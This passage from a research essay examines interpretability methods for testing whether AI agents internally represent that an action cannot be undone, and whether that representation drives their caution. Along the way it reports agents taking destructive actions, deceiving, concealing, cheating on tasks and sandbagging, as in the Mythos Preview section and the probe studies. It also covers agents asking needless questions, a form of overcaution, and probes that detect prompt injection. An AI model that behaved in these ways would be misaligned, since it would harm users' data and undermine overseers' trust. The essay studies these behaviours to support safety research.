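| Later action, after random steering at the same token | −0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 |
| Later action, after steering with the action direction at the later decision point | 0.0435 | 0.2118 | 0.0944 |

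The judgement row isn't comparable with the others, because m_A averages over all the tokens of a tool call. The important comparison is among the action rows. In all three models, the judgement direction's effect on the action was statistically indistinguishable from a random direction's.

The researchers also used activation patching, which does not use gradients. They took 60 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the policy allowed the action, and swapped the activations just before the verdict, in both directions. The swap measurably changed the judgement in Mistral and Gemma. When the researchers kept the written verdict fixed, the swap had almost no effect on the later action in any of the models.

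However, fixing the verdict prevents judgement from affecting action in the most obvious way, which is through the model reading the verdict it has just written. When the researchers wrote ALLOW or BLOCK into the action prompt themselves, BLOCK shifted the preference away from the forbidden call by 0.10 to 0.15, far more than any judgement direction did. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the model's own verdict. The action moved by 0.135 on average when the changed verdict appeared in the text, and hardly at all after the other swaps.

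So a verdict can influence the action once the agent has written it down, but the internal state behind the verdict seems to have little influence of its own. If an agent calls `archive.finalize()` without first writing down whether the call can be undone, being able to answer that question correctly may not help it.

A single direction might miss other ways in which judgement controls action, so Chen and colleagues also compared a set of 16 judgement directions with a set of 16 action directions. At the layers where the action directions worked best, the two sets overlapped by about 1 to 3%, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Two sets for the same outcome, built from separate halves of the data, overlapped by 42 to 55%, so noise alone doesn't explain the low overlap. In Mistral, the action direction had almost the same effect after everything it shared with the judgement set was removed.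 Overlap also isn't a reliable sign of shared control, since it was highest, at 7.1%, in a layer of Gemma where the action direction barely worked.

These experiments measure a preference between tool calls using probabilities the researchers calculated, and no agent executed any of the calls. A shift in m_A may be too small to change which call is most probable, and an agent in a real session can reconsider, ask a question or try a call that wasn't on the list. The results are good evidence that a verdict is a poor substitute for a choice of action, but m_A is also only an indirect measure of what an agent would do.

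### Counting actions

Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap outside safety, in whether models call a tool when they need one. Across four models, the decision to call a calculator did not match the model's actual need in 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. For a search tool on factual questions, the mismatch was 30.8 to 41.8%. In most of the individual errors the researchers traced in two of the models, a probe correctly identified whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite. The probe was highly confident in many of these cases.

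They then used the probe to control tool calls, forcing the model to start one if the probe detected a need and preventing one otherwise. On arithmetic, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The activations therefore contained information that would have improved the models' decisions. Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, which assumes that the model knows whatever a probe can read. It may be safer to say that the models didn't make full use of the information.

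An intervention on how the agent represents irreversibility has to be judged by what the agent does. Suppose that steering along the direction v raises the share of runs in which the model answers "no" to "Can anyone undo this?" from 30% to 90%, but lowers the share in which the agent calls `archive.finalize()` only from 50% to 48%. The direction then controls the model's answers about irreversibility but explains almost nothing about the agent's caution. If the agent's calls change and its answers don't, the direction may be worth investigating further, even though a test based on the answers would have rejected it.

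Counting calls by name can also be misleading, because an agent that stops calling `archive.finalize()` might delete the same records with a Python script, and one that still makes the call might have copied the records to another server first. The agent should run in a sandbox, where researchers can let it finish and then try to recover the records, as they did when labelling the actions. They can note whether the records survived and, separately, whether the agent asked the operator, made a backup, found another route or abandoned the task. If running every condition this way is impractical, they can screen directions with a scored preference like m_A and run only the most promising ones and their controls in the sandbox.

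## Comparing the model before and after safety training

Interventions on a finished agent can show that it holds back because of an internal state for irreversibility, but not how it came to rely on that state or whether it still will after the next round of training. To find out, researchers can run the same tests on *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a model's weights from different stages of training. They can start with the *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, and the safety training part of it teaches caution.

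A base model is trained on many manuals and incident reports, so it may already represent whether an action can be undone. Safety training may then connect avoidance to that representation, to alarming words, or to both. If every dangerous action in the safety training data also has alarming wording, all three solutions receive the same reward, so the data does not favour avoidance based on irreversibility.

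### What to compare

The researcher gives every checkpoint the same prompts and repeats the interventions at each. The researcher also fits a new probe at each checkpoint and applies the base model's probe unchanged to the later ones. In this invented example, a developer trains one base model in two ways, which leaves agent A's caution connected to irreversibility and agent B's to alarming words. The AUROCs come from prompts that balance wording and consequence.

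| Measurement | Base model | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a new irreversibility probe | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| AUROC of the base model's probe, unchanged | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Fall in stops at `archive.finalize()` after removing the irreversibility direction | 2 points | 41 points | 3 points |
| Fall in stops at `rm -rf build/` after removing the direction for alarming words | 3 points | 4 points | 38 points |

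The probes don't distinguish the two agents, because both inherited the representation of irreversibility from the base model. Only the interventions show that agent B doesn't use it.

The small falls in the base model's stopping rate could be misleading, because a model that stops at only 4% of calls can't fall by more than 4 percentage points, whatever the researcher removes. Scoring the model's preference between tool calls, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this problem and also works on a base model that rarely writes a valid call.

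### Readable before training, usable after it

A model can contain information that it does not yet act on. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* compared base and instruction-tuned models on a benchmark of requests that each need a particular tool. For each tool, the researchers averaged a model's activations over requests that needed it. They then matched the activation for a new request to the closest average. In four base models from the Gemma and Llama families, this identified the correct tool for 61 to 82% of requests, while the models' own output named it for 2 to 10%. Instruction-tuned versions of three of these models named the correct tool 90 to 95% of the time.

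The base models' activations may have contained only the topic of the request, rather than a choice of tool that training later taught the models to write down. A small text encoder that saw only the request, with no list of tools, identified the correct tool 81% of the time. The gap also isn't universal. Qwen 3 4B's base version named the correct tool for 58% of requests, and for 80% when the researchers started the answer for it in the right format. Starting the answer didn't fix the problem in the two Gemma base models they tried it on.

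Applying one model's averages to the other's activations gives evidence that the two stages share a representation. In a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, the tuned model's averages identified the tool from the base model's activations 55% of the time, compared with 60% for the base model's own averages and 20% for chance. At the last layer, the tuned model's averages were right only 31% of the time, compared with 57% for the base model's own. Transfer was also much weaker when each model used its own prompt template, so a study of irreversibility should give all checkpoints the same plain template, without the chat markers that only later checkpoints have learned.

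Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, provide a clearer case of training connecting a behaviour to a representation the model already had. The behaviour was backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and goes back. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and added it to those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of that model trained to reason. This made the reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect on the base model, so the direction's effect on backtracking came from the training. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) cites several other studies that suggest reasoning training reuses existing representations. Safety training may or may not work the same way.

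In the equivalent experiment, a researcher would take the irreversibility direction from the base model and use it to steer both checkpoints. If steering makes only the trained agent stop, training has given that direction a new effect. The researcher would still need the controls for harm, alarming words and missing permission, since training could give any of these the same effect.

### Testing an old direction on a new model

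If the base model's direction has no effect on the trained agent, the agent may still represent irreversibility, but along a different direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found something similar for refusal. Base models also have refusal directions, but post-training changes them, and the base model's direction had only a limited effect on later versions. An earlier study it discusses found that the finished model's refusal direction did transfer to the base model.

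In the exploratory study *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked harm, a rival concept to irreversibility, through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from near its random starting weights to the finished assistant. At each checkpoint they computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harm. These directions separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones with AUROCs of about 0.9 or higher, even near the start of training, when the model could hardly have had a concept of harm.

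A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can work on it by detecting vocabulary. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, the early AUROCs fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8, then gradually rose as training continued. Some of the remaining signal probably came from differences between the two datasets that supplied the harmful and harmless prompts. A near-random checkpoint is therefore a useful control when probing for irreversibility. If a probe scores about as well on it as on the trained agent, the score is weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

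Directions from very early checkpoints worked throughout most of pretraining but less well after post-training. Directions from later in pretraining worked on both pretraining and post-training checkpoints. The directions for all seven categories also rotated sharply when post-training began, which suggests that training had reorganised the activations generally. Researchers who find that their irreversibility direction rotates during safety training should check whether directions for unrelated concepts, such as colours, rotate just as far.

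Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished model, which without steering refused about 32% of a mixture of harmful and benign prompts. Harm directions from late pretraining changed the refusal rate modestly, while those from post-training checkpoints changed it much more. Adding the harm direction could push refusals close to 100%, but subtracting it lowered them only a little. Refusal apparently has other triggers besides harm, which adding the direction alone would not have shown.

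### Fitting a new probe after the removal

Repeating the removal at each checkpoint only helps if the removal erases the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that deleting a single direction often fails to do this. The experiments used small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the direction that a probe had found, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In one transformer, both the old and the new probe were 100% accurate, even though the removal had reduced the model's accuracy on the task by nearly a third.

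Suppose a model stores a value y twice, as the activation h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Removing that probe's direction gives (0, y), but a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second copy. The model's behaviour collapses if its later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

If a model contains two copies of its representation of irreversibility, safety training might shift the agent's reliance from one to the other. Removing the direction found in the base model could then make the base model less cautious but leave the trained agent unaffected. A researcher could easily mistake this result for evidence that the trained agent had stopped using irreversibility.

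Jiang recommends an existing method called *iterative nullspace projection*. The researcher removes a probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. They then remove all these directions while the model runs, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when the probe directions were removed, but less than 3% when random directions were removed. Removing a single direction had barely affected one of these models.

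Each extra direction removed for irreversibility may also contain information about harm or permission, so the researcher should check that probes for these concepts still work afterwards. The method also leaves behind any information about irreversibility that only a nonlinear probe could read. Still, training one more probe takes little compute, and any study that reports a removal with no effect should at least do this.

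### Mythos Preview and its base model

Anthropic made part of this comparison for Claude Mythos Preview. As in the steering experiments, the researchers cut transcripts just before the model misbehaved, but here both the base model and the final model continued them. Destructive actions, deception and concealment were modestly less common in the final model. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased the most.

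Two biases affect the measured fall in destructive actions, in opposite directions. Every transcript came from a post-trained model that had already misbehaved, so the test leaves out situations in which only the base model would have misbehaved, which makes post-training look less effective than it was. The second bias arises because a base model continues text in the style in which it began. Anthropic notes that the transcripts may already have contained subtle misbehaviour, which would raise the base model's rate of destructive actions and make post-training look more effective. It also points out that the natural behaviour of a base model in an agent's role is hard to define.

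The transcripts again cover only cases where the agent failed to hold back. To study what training taught the agent about holding back, researchers would also need transcripts in which the trained agent stopped before a destructive call, so that they could check whether the base model stops there too.

The researchers also compared activations in the base and final models on identical text. Emotion vectors were mostly about as active in both, but persona vectors for rigour were more active in the final model. Steering an earlier version towards rigour had made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, so this fits Anthropic's suggestion that post-training trained the model to think before acting. That would be a third explanation for caution, in which training strengthens a general habit of checking and the model notices irreversibility, or an alarming word, only after it begins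 to deliberate.

Anthropic could not trace the changes in behaviour to particular internal representations, partly because the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training. A feature's influence on behaviour can be modelled roughly as its activation multiplied by its effect per unit of activation. With invented numbers, if the activation rises from 2 to 2.2 while the effect per unit rises from 1 to 4, the influence grows from 2 to 8.8. A researcher who measured only activations would see a 10% rise and probably dismiss the feature. In Anthropic's data, a feature's causal effect had no clear correlation with how much its activation had shifted, so measuring activation shifts is a poor substitute for measuring causal effects.

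The researchers sometimes got better results from a much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases or commands from an unwanted behaviour. In some cases, they found examples that had specifically reinforced the behaviour. They concluded that such data may explain at least some of the changes better than general, abstract mechanisms do.

This finding makes it somewhat more plausible that dangerous-looking words trigger the agent's caution, but the evidence is indirect because the finding concerns unwanted actions. Those could come from a few badly designed tasks that reward a specific shortcut, while caution might come from varied examples and written principles that encourage a more general rule. String matching also favours specific explanations, because it can find a repeated command but not an abstract lesson spread over thousands of differently worded examples. Researchers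 with access to the data could use the same search to find examples that rewarded stopping at `rm -rf` or `DROP TABLE`, then test whether the agent also stops at irreversible calls that resemble nothing in the data.

### Calibrating the tests on agents with known training

Nobody outside the developer knows which cues a commercial agent learned from, and the developer may not know either, so the internal tests could give a wrong answer without anyone noticing. The proposed remedy is to try the tests first on agents whose training cues the researchers chose.

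Two copies of one model receive rewards for stopping before irreversible actions and going ahead with reversible ones. For the first copy, the documentation of every irreversible action contains the word "WARNING", and the documentation of reversible actions never does. For the second, the word never appears, so the copy has to work out whether a backup covers the file. The tasks are otherwise the same.

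Next, the researchers confirm that the agents behave differently on new tools. These invented figures show how often each agent should stop if the training worked.

| New test case | Trained with the warning word | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning word, irreversible | 94% | 88% |
| No warning word, irreversible | 12% | 85% |
| Warning word, reversible | 90% | 14% |
| No warning word, reversible | 6% | 9% |

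This step is necessary because irreversibility predicts the reward as well as the word does, so the first agent might learn to check for backups anyway. If both agents behave alike, the researchers have no known difference to look for with the internal tests, and they need to change the training. For instance, they could add irreversible actions that don't contain the word and reward the first agent for going ahead.

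Analysts who don't know which agent is which then run the probes, examine the features and repeat the interventions. They should work only from the internal results, because they could identify the agents from the stopping rates alone. With ten pairs of agents, each from a separate training run, someone guessing at random would identify at least nine pairs correctly only about 1% of the time.

Some earlier work used parts of this design. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* built synthetic training data that separates the requested task, such as "design", from its object, such as a cycle or a bomb, to study what safety training changes inside a model. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 in an ordinary evaluation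 where the text could reveal the behaviour. For bias, the AUROC was 0.58 instead of 0.74. Filtering the telltale text out of ordinary evaluations also made the probes do worse. Both results suggest that the probes had relied on that text.

In the proposed test, similar probe scores for the two agents would not be surprising, since both may have inherited a representation of irreversibility from the same base model. But removing the irreversibility direction should make the second agent less cautious and barely affect the first, while removing a direction for the warning word should do the reverse.

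If the interventions can't distinguish the agents either, the tests are inadequate, because the difference in behaviour proves that the two agents compute something differently. The directions may be wrong, removing them may leave a second copy of the same information intact, or the difference may be in layers that nobody examined. Until researchers fix the tests, they can't use them to establish why a commercial agent holds back, whatever the results. Behavioural tests on balanced prompts would then be better evidence, since they could distinguish the two agents.

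Success would only partly carry over to commercial agents, because an agent with a single, perfectly consistent cue is an easy case and real training data mixes many cues. A harder version would include agents for which the warning word accompanies 70% or 90% of irreversible actions, and check whether the measured reliance on the word rises with its effect on behaviour. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests whenever a developer trains the agent further. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* notes that even fine-tuning on benign data can degrade a model's safety, so an agent that held back for the right reason at one checkpoint may not do so at the next.

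## Judging a complete set of results

After running all of these tests on an agent, researchers have to decide whether the results justify saying that it represents irreversibility. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation, which would make the question trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that helps explain what a system does.

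### Criteria for a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies the stricter sense to language models and proposes three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

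Information is the easiest of these to test. Let Z be the label, reversible or irreversible. The mutual information between Z and the activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average log loss on new prompts can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half the actions are irreversible, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about irreversibility. This is a low bar because, as the interpretability survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes, the model may not use that information.

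To test whether a model uses a property, researchers reduce the information about that property in an activation, leave the activation's other information unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Harding gives the example of a model that, after "the man with the children", assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". Removing the information about singular and plural should bring both closer to 50%. If the model switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output might be worse, but the change would have nothing to do with number. For irreversibility, the agent should treat files without a backup more like files with one. If it starts misspelling its commands instead, its output has got worse, but this isn't evidence that it was using irreversibility.

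The misrepresentation criterion is more controversial. One argument for it is that carrying information may not be enough for a representation. On Dretske's account, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, a state can't carry the information that a backup exists unless there is one, whereas a belief that a backup exists can be false. But Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the criterion because a mostly wrong representation can still guide behaviour well. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, when a map should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. This objection seems important for irreversibility, since an agent that tracked whether its actions were permanent only when deleting files would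 lack the general concept.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation of truth. A model's internal state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant, because any state that represents truth could mark a claim incorrectly. The table adapts the four criteria to irreversibility.

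| Criterion | What it requires of an irreversibility state |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is usually right when the agent has clear information, such as a manual stating that no copy will remain |
| Coherence | It is the same for "the backup includes `ledger.csv`" and "`ledger.csv` is not missing from the backup", and it marks a pair of deletions as irreversible if either one is |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it the same way for files, emails and payments |
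| Use | The agent relies on it when choosing what to do |

Accuracy alone can be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein re-tested probes for telling true statements from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but between 40 and 60% accurate once the dataset included negated statements. An irreversibility probe could easily have the same problem, because documentation often describes what a backup does not cover.

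It is harder to test whether an agent uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical property, because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on the agent's goals. True beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one. Researchers could use this dependence in a test by reversing the agent's goal. Suppose an operator asks the agent to permanently destroy a former customer's data, and one of the two available tools leaves a copy in the backups. If the agent uses an internal state that represents irreversibility, it should choose the tool that leaves no copy, and removing the state should make it choose the wrong tool more often. A state that only made the agent hold back would instead push it away from the tool that leaves no copy.

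### Telling the agent falsely that a backup exists

In this proposed test of misrepresentation, an agent is about to delete `ledger.csv` in a sandbox that holds no other copy. A status page either falsely lists last night's backup as including `ledger.csv` but not `orders.csv`, or correctly lists it as including `orders.csv` but not `ledger.csv`. The two pages use the same words, and the deletion is irreversible in both versions. If the agent's caution depends on a representation of irreversibility, the false page should make it represent the file as recoverable, and it should delete the file more often than when it sees the true page.

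The researchers can then correct the agent's internal state while it works from the false page, by setting the component along the irreversibility direction to its value from the true version of the page. If the agent now keeps the file, the incorrect state probably caused its mistake. This follows Harding's test for misrepresentation, in which correcting an activation should improve the output.

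A model that understands the page will respond to it, so this version is fairly easy to pass. A claim that the model has reason to doubt makes a harder test. Suppose the researchers write 100 prompts in which the false page is two weeks old. In this invented example, the state indicates a recoverable file in 60 prompts, and the agent deletes the file in 51 of those but in only 4 of the other 40. The action then varies with the state, even though the page always makes the same claim. As with the probes, the researchers should measure the state before the agent reaches the operator's request.

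A false backup also makes the deletion seem less harmful, so a representation of harm could produce the same results. Researchers can again separate the two explanations by using the requested invoice, which is harmless either way, and falsely telling the agent that the mail server holds messages for ten minutes.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied a similar relationship between belief and action, where the belief was about whether a request is ambiguous. The agent read a task, such as shipping Sam's draft, saw three items in a workspace, and could either act or ask a question. Models from four families asked a needless question on 84 to 90% of clear requests. A probe showed that these models had correctly registered the requests as clear, and changing this internal state in either direction did not affect whether they asked. Phi-4, from a fifth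 family, asked needlessly on only 36% of clear requests, and its internal state differed on those requests, as if it had misread them. Only Phi-4's errors resemble the pattern that the false-backup test is meant to detect, in which a wrong state accompanies a wrong action.

### Two agents, tested in full

Suppose researchers run the tests on two agents and get the results below, which are invented for illustration. They trained both probes on shell deletions, with wording and consequence balanced. Cells with two percentages show the rates before and after removing the probe's direction.

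| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC on new shell prompts | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Probe AUROC on unseen domains | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Text-only AUROC on unseen domains | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| SAE features closest to the direction | active on permanent losses in several domains | active on `rm`, `DROP` and "purge" |
| Unrecoverable deletions, all tools | 4%, 31% | 40%, 55% |
| Unrecoverable deletions, calls with alarming words | 3%, 30% | 4%, 33% |
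| Unrecoverable deletions, innocuously named tools | 5%, 32% | 76%, 77% |
| Reversible deletions, calls with alarming words | 78%, 79% | 5%, 34% |
| Unrecoverable deletions, all tools, after removing control directions | 5–6% | 40–42% |
| Only copy deleted with an innocuous tool: true page, then false page | 5%, 78% | 76%, 79% |

The control directions include random directions and directions for harm, missing permission and alarming words. With 400 runs per condition, the 95% interval for agent A's increase from 4% to 31% is about 22 to 32 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation for the increase.

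The strongest conclusion the results support about agent A is that, in this model and on prompts like these, an internal state tracks whether the agent can undo an action, and the agent's caution partly depends on that state. The information carries over to new domains, removing it makes the agent less careful even with innocuous tools, and the agent acts on a false belief about a backup. The dependence is only partial. Agent A makes about 80% of matched reversible calls, so unrecoverable deletions would have risen to roughly 80% if the removal had made permanent losses look fully reversible and nothing else had held the agent back. They rose from 4% to 31%, which is about 36% of the possible increase, (31 − 4)/(80 − 4).

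For agent B, we can conclude only that the direction supports its caution around alarming words. Removing the direction makes the agent less cautious about calls containing those words, whether or not the calls are reversible, so the words don't seem to prompt a check for backups. With innocuous-sounding tools, agent B usually deletes the only copy whatever the status page shows. But it may still have an abstract representation of irreversibility, because its probe may have learned an easier cue from the shell prompts.

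Changing one number can change either verdict. If removing a control direction had raised agent A's unrecoverable deletions to 28%, the rise to 31% would be only weak evidence for an effect specific to irreversibility. The researchers could still say that the activations contain information about irreversibility in several domains, but the intervention would mainly have shown that disturbing this model's activations makes unrecoverable deletions more likely.

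If agent B's probe had scored 0.90 on unseen domains instead of 0.58, it would probably have found a general representation of irreversibility that the agent fails to use when the wording is bland. That would suggest training the agent to act on information it already has, since teaching it to recognise more hazards might do little.

### Limits of a positive result

Agent A's results could still come from a rival concept that nobody tested. For example, irreversible steps often come at the end of a task, so the state might partly track how close the agent is to finishing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes that detect when an agent has just read malicious instructions in a tool's output. Such probes have reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly position, reach 0.91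 to 0.98 on their own.

Checking whether a simple rule can recover the answer from the prompt can catch some of these rival explanations early. The original plan for *Before the Choice* (2026) was to test whether models represent where an unchosen option would have led. In all 300 pilot problems, the answer corresponded to the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a model could have found it without working out where any option led. The researchers replaced this target before studying any activations.

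Some rival properties may be impossible to separate from irreversibility. Harding accepts that if two properties are closely correlated, it can be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Nearly every irreversible action changes something, so there may be no fact about whether agent A's state means "can't be undone" or "a change that can't be undone".

Several mechanisms may also act together. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of representation at once. Harding notes that back-up mechanisms in later layers can hide the effect of an intervention. Agent A may therefore rely on irreversibility more than the 36% suggests, or something else, such as a general reluctance to delete files, may account for the rest.

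The verdict also applies only to the model and prompts tested. Zavattari and colleagues had to screen thirteen model families to find five that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted directly. They wrote down in advance a rule for predicting which kind of retraining would fix a model, but the rule failed on a new family, and so did its revision. Results from a few models can therefore fail to predict how the next one will behave, even when the behaviour is well understood.

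An agent can represent a loss as permanent and cause it anyway, because the task outweighs the concern. Researchers could distinguish this from a representation that never affects action by varying the pressure to finish. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of a file when its deadline is in five minutes but stops when it has a week, and removing the irreversibility direction makes it delete the file even with a week. The representation then does affect the agent's choice, but a short deadline can override it. An agent that is cautious about permanence can still make serious mistakes because, as Waghmare and Sufi note, an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

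### Limits of a null result

Before concluding that an agent doesn't represent irreversibility because a search found no such representation, researchers should check that the agent can identify irreversible actions when asked. *Before the Choice* similarly requires models to show they can use a task's rules before it looks for a representation of possible paths. If an agent can't tell which files are backed up, a failed search is only weak evidence about agents that can.

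Even if the agent passes this check, the information may be spread over many layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) patched activations in GPT-OSS-20B while it moved through a grid towards a goal. The donor activations came from a version where the agent or the goal was in a different place, which changed the best move. Patching one layer at a time changed the move in none of 456 runs, but patching all the layers together always changed it. Patching never changed the move in 144 control runs where both versions had the same best move, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Researchers who had patched only single layers could easily have concluded that the model didn't use the information.

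Information can also be available in a form that a linear direction doesn't capture. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a nonlinear readout of the model's reasoning predicted how settled its next action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The paper's attempts to steer the same activations, described earlier, failed, but they covered only particular layers and directions.

A search for a direction can fail because it uses the wrong layer or too weak an intervention. Zavattari and colleagues could use a single direction to control whether their agents asked a question, but the right layer was between 55 and 81% of the way through the model, depending on the model family. In four of the five families, they stopped only 12 to 20% of needless questions when they set the component along this direction to its average value from runs in which the agent acted. A stronger setting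 stopped 72 to 100% across all five, while random directions changed at most one case in 74. Reading activations at the wrong token would cause a similar failure.

Small samples can also hide a real effect. If removing a direction raises the rate of unrecoverable deletions from 4% to 12%, researchers would usually miss the increase with 50 runs per condition. They would need about 180 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it.

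### Relying on behavioural tests instead

Given these limits, a developer might reasonably skip the internal tests and instead test the agent on hundreds of novel hazards, such as invented tools with blandly worded documentation. This measures whether the agent avoids destructive actions, which is the outcome that matters most. It requires no assumptions about directions or layers, and it works on models whose activations are unavailable. It would also have revealed the failure of agent B, which deletes the only copy in 76% of runs with innocuous tools when its activations are unaltered.

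Behaviour in new situations can also be evidence about a model's internal processing. Yetman discusses Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Even when the training data left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% of the model's moves were legal on a test set that included those games. Memorised sequences can't easily explain this. Yetman considers such results strongly suggestive of representation, though not conclusive. Similarly, an agent that stops before causing a permanent loss with a tool it has never seen is probably not just recognising the tool's name.

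Simple behavioural experiments can also make it unnecessary to investigate a model's internals. Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study agents that repeated a question the user had already answered, which happened in 45 to 67% of cases across three models. The agents stopped doing this when the software showed them their own previous question.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside models partly because behavioural evidence about them is limited. They wrote in 2024 about models that only produced text, and their argument is weaker for agents that carry out long tasks with tools. Even extensive tests, though, cover only some situations. If an agent handles 500 novel hazards without a mistake, its failure rate on similar hazards is probably below about 0.6%, but a developer can't learn from this result which other hazards count as similar. An agent that tracks harm and one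 that tracks irreversibility could both pass all 500 tests, then behave differently when a permanent action seems harmless.

Internal tests can help identify why the agent held back, and therefore where it might fail. They can also suggest better repairs. In four of the five families that Zavattari and colleagues studied, training the model to recognise clear requests would have targeted an ability it already had. Steering removed most of the simulated burden on the model's supervisor when it was applied only if one probe indicated a clear request and another predicted that the model would ask a question. An instruction in the prompt increased the burden.

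Behavioural tests should probably still decide whether an agent is safe enough to use, since internal tests can mislead in many ways. Internal results are more useful for choosing which behavioural tests to run next. Suppose the researchers find that agent A's probe drops from 0.90 to 0.60 when the documentation describes backups with double negatives. They can predict that the agent will permanently delete more files in these cases, then test the prediction by running the unaltered agent on new prompts of this kind. If the agent remains just as cautious, the probe may have been reading a state that the agent doesn't rely on, or the agent may have another way of recognising the loss.
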